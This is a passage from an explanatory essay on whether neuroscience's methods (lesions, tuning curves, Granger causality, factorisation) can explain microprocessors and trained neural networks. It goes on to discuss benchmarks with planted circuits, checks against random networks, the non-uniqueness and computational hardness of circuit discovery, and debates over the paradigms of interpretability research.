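The type of lesion also affects the result, just as the replacement value does when researchers ablate part of a language model. Forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it is normally on throughout the start-up, so this test won't identify it as essential, however important it is. Forcing transistors off would probably have produced a different list of essential ones.

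### Misleading recordings

Jonas and Kording treated the chip's transistors like neurons, counting each switch from off to on as a spike. They then compared each transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single smooth peak like the tuning curves in neuroscience textbooks. None of the five examples they published has any direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably reflects different stages of the game. If the screen is dark while a game does one kind of calculation, the transistors involved in that calculation will appear tuned to dark pixels.

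"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" next examined 64 transistors together. Most pairs were hardly correlated, yet the number active at the same moment varied in a way that independent transistors could not produce. Researchers have found this combination in real neurons and have often hoped that it would reveal how the neurons interact. However, it can arise simply because weak correlations add up. If 64 equally variable units have an average pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the variance of their total is 1 + 63 × 0.05, or about four, times what it would be if they were independent. Very different systems can therefore produce the same pattern, including the chip, whose transistors interact in simple ways.

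Neuroscientists often record the average activity of a patch of tissue. Jonas and Kording similarly averaged the switching of nearby transistors and found rhythms that differed from region to region. The rhythms were weaker at higher frequencies, in roughly the same pattern as in brains. Some neuroscientists take this pattern as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about where information goes.

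They also used these regional averages to estimate which regions influence which others, with a method called Granger causality. It predicts a region's future activity twice, first from that region's own past and then from its own past plus that of a second region. If the second prediction is better, the second region is said to "Granger-cause" activity in the first.

The method correctly found that the decoder affects the bits that record the processor's status, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it also found communication between two parts of the decoder that actually work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A false link can appear between two regions when a third sends them an irregular signal that reaches one slightly before the other, because the earlier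 activity then predicts the later activity without causing it.

A later study measured how often such methods go wrong. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, briefly changed the state of each transistor that behaved differently from the others and noted which transistors changed almost immediately afterwards. In one early stretch of a game, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. They then tested whether several methods could identify the causal pairs from ordinary recordings. These are the averages for Donkey Kong:

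| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Network trained on known causal pairs | 0.97 | 0.48 |

All three methods usually score causal pairs above non-causal ones, so they look good when measured by the area under the ROC curve, which the discoverers of the Jennifer Aniston cell also used. But when over 99 per cent of pairs are non-causal, false alarms can far outnumber true links even if the false-alarm rate is low. Average precision is the share of the pairs a method picks out that are really causal, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. By that measure, Granger causality did much better than guessing, but most of the links it proposed were false.

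The trained network did well even on games it had not seen, but it had learned from half of the chip's transistors, whose causal links Wang and Kording already knew. Nobody has comparable knowledge of half of a brain. The experiment also exposes another problem for lesion studies, because the effect of changing transistor 452 depended on timing. The change affected hardly any other transistors at one moment, several at another and many at a third, although the wiring stayed the same.

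Finally, Jonas and Kording analysed all 3,510 transistors as a population. They approximated the activity as a sum of six components:

activity of transistor i at time t ≈ w₁ᵢh₁(t) + w₂ᵢh₂(t) + … + w₆ᵢh₆(t)

Each h is a signal that changes over time, each w is how strongly a transistor follows that signal, and neither can be negative. The six signals were compared with 25 known ones inside the chip. One closely followed the clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory.

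This is the most successful of the analyses. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might learn from it that the chip has a two-phase clock. However, Jonas and Kording could name the components only because they had the 25 signals to compare them with. They also chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results. Someone without those signals could have chosen a different number and found components that were harder to name.

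### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop in 2015, some neuroscientists accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He objected that brains vary from moment to moment, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. He also said that in the brain the software is the hardware, whereas a processor runs separate software.

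Jonas and Kording note that some of these differences should have made the chip easier to study. It is small, it does exactly the same thing every time, and a damaged transistor stays damaged without any other part adapting. The point about software is harder to answer, because a general-purpose processor was designed so that no part of it would be specific to a game, while evolution and experience can give part of a brain a specific job. The Donkey Kong transistor doesn't cast doubt on Sadagopan and colleagues' face-patch experiment, because face detection is a much more plausible function for a patch of visual cortex than Donkey Kong is for a transistor.

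Starting a game was also a poor behaviour to study. Jonas and Kording concede that they simulated only the start of each game, because the simulator was too slow for real play and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware. The start involves many operations at once, and a lesion that ruins any of them gives the same blank screen. They say the lesion study would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. An experimenter could then have compared a program that only adds with one that only moves numbers, and the transistors essential only to the adding program would mostly have belonged to the adder. They chose not to write such programs because neuroscientists can't make a brain run one computation at a time.

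Other experiments might also have succeeded. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests controlling the voltages on a single transistor to learn what it does, then on a handful to discover the logic gates, and so on up to adders and larger modules. This would very likely work on a chip. Benster adds that it is less clear how to do it in a brain, where nobody knows what level comes above the neuron or whether there is a neat hierarchy.

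Michael Lewicki, a specialist in neural processing quoted in Communications of the ACM, objected that one group's failure is weak evidence of what a whole field could achieve over decades with specialised tools and theories. In practice, researchers would treat the Donkey Kong transistor as a hypothesis and test it on more games, whereas Jonas and Kording mostly applied each method once and stopped. They describe this as a test of the "naïve use" of standard methods, and agree that a theory would have helped, since someone who already suspected the chip contained adders could have looked for them.

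They still argue that methods which can't cope with a simple processor are unlikely to work on a brain. That doesn't follow, because a method can depend on something that brains have and chips lack, such as areas with specialised jobs. The false results are more useful than the general failure. If a method finds brightness tuning in parts of a chip that have nothing to do with brightness, finding such tuning in a brain is not enough to show what the tuned cells do. Neuroscientists need a further reason to think the brain is different, and in the best cases, such as the face patch, they have one.

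### Is a trained network more like the chip or the brain?

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that trained networks are more like brains than like processors in the way that matters most. Engineers designed the levels of a computer to be independent, so a transistor designer can ignore the games that will run on it. Neither learning in a brain nor training a network keeps levels separate in this way. Training adjusts all the weights together, a little at a time, according to how well the whole network performs. The essay suggests that this ties the activity of individual parts more closely to things in the outside world, which would explain why researchers find Jennifer Aniston cells in brains and interpretable units in networks but nothing similar in a processor.

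The explanation is plausible, and the effects of damage fit it. Disabling a single transistor stopped all three games 44 per cent of the time, whereas removing the bed unit from Zhou and colleagues' scene classifier hardly changed its overall accuracy. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that artificial networks are better than a processor for testing neuroscientists' tools, because their units compute weighted sums of many inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the activity of trained vision networks predicts activity in the visual cortex.

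Finding more units with apparent meanings doesn't show that the meanings are right. The butterfly unit in AlexNet and the song neuron in BERT both looked meaningful. A language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, much as the chip uses the same transistors for every game. So an attention head that copies names could be essential for a test about who gave a drink to whom without being specialised for that test. The search for Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions probably mistook essential parts for specialised ones.

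Lesioning single parts can also mislead in a network with far fewer parts than the chip. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) damaged every unit and connection of a network that plays an arcade game, and compared the effects of single lesions with those of damaging several elements at once. Single lesions gave a biased picture of what each element contributed.

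### Networks with planted algorithms

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists should routinely try new methods on systems whose workings they know. AI researchers can go further and build a network that runs an algorithm they chose, so they know what a method should find. David Lindner and colleagues did this in 2023 with Tracr, a program that translates short, human-written algorithms into the weights of a transformer.

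One such algorithm computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the tokens x, a, x, b, it first marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, giving 1, 0, 1, 0. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. In the transformer, an MLP block can produce the marks and an attention head can average them. The researcher knows which head does the averaging, so a method that attributes it to a different head is wrong.

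Tracr's networks are unusually tidy, however. Each variable in the algorithm has its own place in the residual stream, and most of the weights are zero. A method that looks at one coordinate at a time would do very well on such a network but might fail on a language model with overlapping features. Lindner and colleagues recognised this and also compressed some of their networks into fewer dimensions to study superposition.

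InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of more realistic networks. The researchers start with an algorithm and decide which component of the network should hold each of its variables. During training, they repeatedly replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, as in activation patching. They penalise the network if its answer differs from the one the algorithm gives when the corresponding variable is swapped. They also penalise it if swapping the activation of any component outside the planned circuit changes the answer. The trained networks follow the planned algorithm, but their weights look much more like those of an ordinary network.

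Even so, these networks are easier to study than ordinary ones. The second penalty trains away the backup components and small side effects that made ablation hard to interpret in the models McGrath and colleagues studied. The researchers also use activation patching to build the answer into the networks, which gives patching-based methods an advantage in finding it.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, includes one of the InterpBench networks alongside four ordinary language models. One part tests how well methods find the circuit responsible for a task. The best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components can be switched off without changing the model's behaviour. The other part tests how well methods find where a model keeps a variable, such as the position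 of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which uses training examples of the variable to learn directions that change the answer correctly when swapped, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual units.

The benchmark allows a fair comparison of methods, but only the InterpBench network has a known circuit. For the ordinary models, the score depends on how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, or how reliably swapping a proposed variable changes the answer, so two different circuits could both score well. The poor result for autoencoders is not very surprising, because distributed alignment search is told which variable to look for and an autoencoder is not. It is more telling that individual units did as well as autoencoder features, since nobody trains those units to be interpretable either.

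Testing a method on a system with known answers is an especially good way to expose scores that measure the wrong thing. Korznikov and colleagues found that some autoencoders with fairly good reconstructions had missed almost all the true features, which they could tell only because they had planted those features themselves. The same autoencoders could have seemed reasonably good on a real language model, where there is no list of true features to check against.

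Lindsay thinks, though, that researchers who test a method on a system with a known answer may steer the analysis towards that answer without noticing and give the method the credit. They also tend to build in algorithms that people can easily understand, which favours methods that look for such algorithms, although a trained network may work in a way that nobody has thought of. Lindsay recommends using ordinary trained networks and judging an explanation by whether it predicts the results of new experiments. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing brackets meets this standard because it led them to correctly predict new mistakes.

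Both kinds of test are worth doing. An explanation can pass a prediction test even if it works only for the experiments someone happened to try, and testing with planted algorithms can reveal that. To avoid the steering that worries Lindsay, one team could plant the algorithm and another could look for it without being told what it is.

### Networks with nothing to find

A simpler check is to apply a method to an untrained network. If it gives the same kind of answer as it does for a trained network, the answer can't depend on what the trained network has learned. Researchers used the same reasoning when they tested lesion network mapping by moving patients' lesions to random places.

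Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backward, and observed how the maps changed. They also trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, so the labels had no real connection to the pictures.

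Maps based on simple gradients changed when the weights did, as they should. But a popular method called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised the upper layers, which combine simple shapes into objects. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier. To a person, a neat outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why the network answered "bird".

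Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then scored each feature by how well a short description predicted when it was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

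Features from a random transformer can be easy to describe because the text it processes has structure. The transformer still gives the word "Tuesday" a different pattern of activations from other words, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. "Active on the word Tuesday" is then an accurate description of the feature, and it would get a high score. The score measures whether a feature is easy to describe, which doesn't require the model to have learned anything about Tuesdays.

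Features from trained models may still be meaningful despite this result, because two features can get the same score when one detects a word and the other detects something more abstract, such as sarcasm, that only a trained model could detect. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and reporting results from a random network alongside those from the trained one.

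Getting different results from a trained network and a random one is weak evidence for a method, since the two networks differ in almost every respect. A method could tell them apart by detecting which words are common, for example, and still be wrong about how the trained network handles grammar. A stricter control would differ from the original only in the ability under study. To test a claimed subject–verb agreement circuit, researchers could train a second model on the same text with singular and plural verbs swapped at random. This model would learn nearly everything the first one learned except agreement, so a method that also found an agreement circuit in it would be detecting something other than agreement.

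## Does complete access to a network remove the difficulties neuroscience faces?

Researchers can read and change everything in an artificial network, so they can plant an algorithm in it or compare it with an untrained copy. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists such advantages in the short note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which he opens by remarking that his job seems much easier than a neuroscientist's.

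### What the experimenter gains

| What researchers have with an artificial network | What neuroscientists face instead |
|---|---|
| Every unit's activation on any number of inputs | Electrodes reach a tiny sample of cells, for a limited number of pictures |
| All the weights | Even a complete map of which cells connect would not give the strength of each connection |
| Exact repeats | The same picture evokes a different number of spikes each time |
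| Reversible changes to single units | Lesions spread and heal, and nobody can undo them |
| Gradients, which give the effect of a small change in any unit | Experimenters have to disturb cells and wait for an effect |
| Identical copies | No two brains contain the same cells |
| Saved stages of training | Researchers can rarely follow the same cells as a brain develops |
| The option to retrain | Nobody can raise the same person twice with one thing changed |

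Olah's note covers the first six rows. Olah also points out that convolutional networks reuse weights, which leaves far fewer distinct units to study. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct units, so people can look at every one. Large language models have far too many MLP neurons to inspect by hand, so researchers depend on automatic labels and the scores used to check them.

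Identical copies of a network make disagreements about it easier to settle. Unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 is a well-known car detector, and anyone who doubts the label can test the same unit on new pictures, which nobody can do with the Jennifer Aniston cell. But only people who have a model's weights can run such tests, and companies keep the weights of many leading models private.

Copies of a network saved during training can reveal changes that can't be seen in the finished network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to do well on new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. Someone who studied only the final network would find the general solution but no trace of the earlier memorising.

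Olah emphasises feature visualisation, which creates images that strongly activate a unit. Ordinary photographs can't easily show whether a unit detects a dog's head, its ear or the way its fur parts, because these usually appear together. In an optimised image, everything should be there because it raised the activation. Such an image is better evidence of what causes the activation than the photographs that activate the unit most, but it shows only one way to activate the unit. It also depends on the constraints researchers add to keep the image natural, as Olah acknowledges.

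Neuroscientists have copied the method by optimising images for a model of a neuron, known as a digital twin. Olah doubts that this establishes the same causal link, because the image may contain things that activate the model but not the neuron. The objection applies to the descriptions of monkey neurons that Lad and colleagues tested only on digital twins.

### What the brain has and networks lack

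Brains also give researchers some clues that artificial networks don't. Brain cells come in types that differ in shape, the genes they use and the chemicals they release. Many cells either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, so knowing a cell's type limits what it could be doing. An artificial unit can have a positive weight to one later unit and a negative weight to another. Artificial networks do have a few kinds of component, such as attention heads and MLP neurons, but the neurons within an MLP block differ only in their weights.

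A brain cell's location is informative too. Long fibres take up space and use energy, so cells that communicate heavily tend to be close together, and neighbouring cells in the visual cortex often respond to lines at similar angles. Brain scans can therefore be useful even though each measurement averages many thousands of cells, and silencing a patch of tissue can have a specific effect.

In an MLP block, by contrast, swapping neurons 12 and 3,000, along with their weights, would leave every output unchanged. Averaging neurons 1 to 100 would mix a hundred signals with no particular connection, and silencing them would be much like silencing a random sample. Location is informative only at a coarse level, such as a unit's layer or, in a convolutional network, the part of the image it covers.

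Human brains also have a common layout. The hippocampus is in roughly the same place in everyone, and monkeys have one too, so researchers can combine results from different patients and use animals to learn about people. But if two language models start training from different random weights, neuron 12 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Researchers therefore can't infer a unit's function from what the unit in the same position does in another model, and have to match units by their activity or effects.

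In a 2019 paper on what it means to understand a network, Lillicrap and Kording accept that a trained image classifier should be far easier to understand than a brain. But they suggest that brains may have features that aid understanding, such as strong modularity, and that if so, researchers should say exactly which features make understanding a brain possible.

### Deciding what to explain

A researcher who has every activation still has to choose which inputs to try. The agreement neuron that responds to both English "it" and Russian nouns looks simple to anyone who tests it only in English. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that careful study of behaviour should guide the search for mechanisms. They recommend looking for odd results in edge cases and for patterns of failure, because two algorithms that give the same answers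 to ordinary questions may fail on different hard ones.

Some methods also require researchers to write down a candidate algorithm before they search a network for it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that these methods can't find an algorithm nobody has thought of.

An explanation can also describe what a network does without identifying a circuit. Barez and colleagues cite work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a few states as each input arrives. For instance, if a network determines whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, the automaton needs only two states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them at each 1. This description could predict every answer without identifying any of the network's units. It might be enough for someone who wants to know what the network computes, but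 not for someone who wants to repair it.

Neuroscientists anticipated this difficulty. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) discusses what it would mean to understand artificial networks whose connections, activity, learning rule and entire training experience are known, and whether researchers could reach the same understanding from fewer measurements. One of its examples is a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions, so a good description needs far fewer than 5,000 numbers at each moment. The useful discovery about such a network is the six dimensions, and a complete recording is only one way to find them.

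Thompson points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that we can judge scientific progress only against a goal. This is easy to forget when a network provides unlimited data, since there is always something more to measure.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even after researchers agree on which behaviour to explain and what kind of explanation to seek, more than one explanation may fit. Suppose a network solves the exclusive-or problem, outputting "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. Unit 1 adds the inputs, and unit 2 is active only when both are 1. The network subtracts twice unit 2's value from unit 1's and outputs "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

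| a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

One researcher says the network uses logic. Unit 1 signals "at least one", unit 2 signals "both", and the answer is "at least one but not both". Another says it does binary addition. Unit 1 holds the sum, unit 2 holds the carry, and the answer is the last digit of the sum. They disagree about whether it matters that unit 1 is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2.

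Activation patching can't settle this. If someone moves unit 1's value from the second row into the last, the result is 1 − 2, or −1, and the answer stays "no". The logical explanation predicts "no" because both signals are still on, and the arithmetical one predicts it because the result is below 0.5. Their predictions also match for every other swap between rows. They differ only if the researchers decide to explain the exact result and not just the answer.

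More than one circuit can also produce the same behaviour. If the network had a second pair of units doing the same job, and answered "yes" when either pair gave a result above 0.5, each pair alone would reproduce the network's behaviour. Two teams could then publish circuits that share no units, and both circuits would pass the usual test.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for cases where more than one explanation fits a network. They used small networks that compute logical functions, so that they could list every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for directions in the network that behaved like its variables, they found that several algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, and that an algorithm could fit perfectly in more than one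 place.

These networks have very few possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model handles far more varied text, which should rule out many candidate explanations, but there are also far more candidates to begin with. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, or only needs to predict what the network will do and how to change it. For many purposes prediction is enough. The risk is that two explanations make the same predictions in everything the researchers tested but different predictions for an input that matters later.

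Evidence of the problem also comes from larger networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. It cites a 2025 result that circuits found with EAP-IG, a widely used gradient-based method, change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. The paper offers stability guarantees that would remove circuits that depend on the choice of examples, but a stable circuit could still be one of several that fit.

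Sparse autoencoders don't avoid the difficulty. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford website, even perfect reconstruction of the activations at a fixed level of sparsity would not uniquely determine an autoencoder's features.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Researchers might hope to avoid some of this by always looking for the smallest circuit that works. A network of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. A search that large isn't necessarily hard, because a clever algorithm can often skip most of the possibilities. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines when such an algorithm could exist.

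They proved that many searches for circuits are NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Here are some of their results for multilayer perceptrons:

| Question about the network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which units are above a threshold for every input in one list and for none in another? | Efficiently solvable |
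| Which units, at most k of them, give the network's answer to this input on their own? | NP-complete |
| Which units, at most k of them, give its answer to every possible input? | Complete for a class thought to be harder than NP |
| Which units, at most k of them, change its answer to this input if removed? | NP-complete |

The first row, the search for what Konorski called gnostic neurons, is easy because a program only has to run the network on the listed inputs and check each unit separately. The other searches are hard because units work in combination. Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard even in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

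An easier task is to find a circuit that has at least one essential unit but may contain many idle ones. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. To find one, researchers can remove units one at a time until the network's answer changes. The units present just before the change form a circuit that still gives the right answer, and the last unit removed is essential to it. With 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method by Conmy and colleagues, which discards components one by one when removing them has little effect, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why published circuits sometimes contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

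These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that finding a good circuit in a particular trained network is hopeless. Programs for other NP-complete problems often solve large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest converting some circuit searches into a form those programs accept. They think the mixed results of existing methods are evidence against real networks being easy cases. This is reasonable, but poor methods or badly chosen behaviours could also explain those results. Researchers can also change the network, as Gao and colleagues did when they trained models with sparse weights.

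Newer work tries to reduce the computation the search needs or make its results more certain. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, an alternative to searching with interventions. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places examined in the model, so which method needs less depends on how many places the researcher includes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees for the circuits it finds and distinguishes four meanings of "minimal".

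Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, used similar proofs to argue that understanding a brain's circuits would also be computationally hard, even with perfect instruments and no other practical obstacles. Complete access therefore can't be expected to remove this difficulty, because lack of access doesn't cause it.

### Explaining the training instead

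One response is to explain how a network is built and trained instead of looking for a short description of the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code, which people can learn and teach, can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They recommend explaining a network by its architecture, its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule, and think neuroscientists should similarly study how brains develop and learn.

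Their argument is about compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and the advice in books falls far short of how the best programs play. Recognising objects is more like Go, because it depends on many particular facts about the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle. A network that uses such facts has to store them somewhere, so a complete description of it can't be short.

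They also reject a comparison between the brain and a gas, which a few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe well despite its enormous number of atoms. The atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of experiences from long ago.

This is a strong argument against a short account of everything a network does, but a weaker one against short accounts of particular behaviours. A paragraph can describe the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, even though a description of the whole model would not fit in a book. Grokking also suggests that training sometimes replaces memorised cases with a more compact solution, at least on tasks that have one. And a training recipe leaves out things that people need to know. For example, Radford and colleagues would not have learned from their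 code for predicting characters in reviews that one unit would follow sentiment.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, by He and colleagues, favours keeping several descriptions. It organises methods from both fields by neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For subject–verb agreement, the first level is the problem itself, making the verb match its subject. The second is the procedure, such as storing whether the subject is plural and carrying that to the verb. The third is the neurons and attention heads that carry out the procedure. Evidence at one level can rule out explanations at another, so this approach helps when several explanations look equally good at a single level, though more than one may remain.

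In a 2025 review of open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues treat the task as reverse engineering. Researchers have to divide the network into parts, describe what each part does and test the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues consider even the first step unsolved. Networks don't divide naturally into their architectural components, and other current methods of dividing them, including sparse autoencoders, lack a solid theory of what the right parts would be.

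Williams and colleagues object to the idea that a network has one correct division into parts, as in Sharkey and colleagues' phrase "carving neural networks at their joints". Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, cells and molecules, and none of these divisions is the only correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network for a given purpose.

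That is sensible as long as the explanations are at different levels or serve different purposes. But if two explanations predict different answers to the same question, at most one of them can be right, so accepting both would be a mistake.

Williams and colleagues also show how philosophy can clarify basic vocabulary. Researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Distinguishing them prevents some confused arguments. For example, researchers could agree that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge but disagree about whether it does so with one neuron or with a direction across many.

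### Is interpretability repeating neuroscience's mistakes?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a field with many results but no agreed framework. Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field has always had a framework because it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of the mind using simple networks. Sharkey thinks this is unfortunate, given how hard it has been to make progress on brains. One commenter on the essay attributes that difficulty both to brains being hard to study and to neuroscientists never having had the right framework.

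*mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes hypothetical physicists who have no concept of entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. They find a quantity that rises both when a gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and conclude that it must be polysemantic. Similarly, a unit that seems to respond to unrelated things might be responding to one thing that people have no concept of.

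A physicist who proposes entropy can calculate how much it will rise in a new experiment. A claim that a puzzling unit stands for a single unfamiliar concept also needs to be tested by predicting new results, as the claim about the Aniston cell did.

The essay also cites the microprocessor, another system open to complete inspection, as a case where lesion experiments failed. It treats activation patching as the same kind of experiment, which goes too far because patching inserts a realistic value, a much gentler change than forcing a transistor permanently on.

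Interpretability researchers have repeated old mistakes from neuroscience despite having complete access to the networks they study. Two examples are BERT's supposed song neuron and the Broca-like lesions in language models, neither of which can be blamed on a shortage of electrodes or patients.

By contrast, Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes, which many people outside the field still dismiss. Borrowing between the two fields also now goes both ways. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscientists who increasingly rank models by how well they predict brain activity, while machine learning researchers have turned to explaining mechanisms. Some of the resemblance between the fields means little, since scientists in almost every field remove or increase something to find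 out what it does.

The strongest argument that interpretability has moved beyond neuroscience rests on tests that have no equivalent in brains. Olah's note describes work from 2021 in which Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large piece of a vision network by hand and inserted it into the model. Two years earlier, Lillicrap and Kording had said that a useful language for describing networks would let people build powerful ones directly, without training. The handwritten piece meets that standard for only part of a network.

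Researchers have also corrected many of their mistakes about artificial networks quickly. They needed only some more text to correct the label of BERT's song neuron, whereas neuroscientists are still arguing about the Jennifer Aniston cell more than twenty years after its discovery. But more text would not have helped researchers choose between the logical and arithmetical explanations of the two-unit network, because both already fit all four of its possible inputs.
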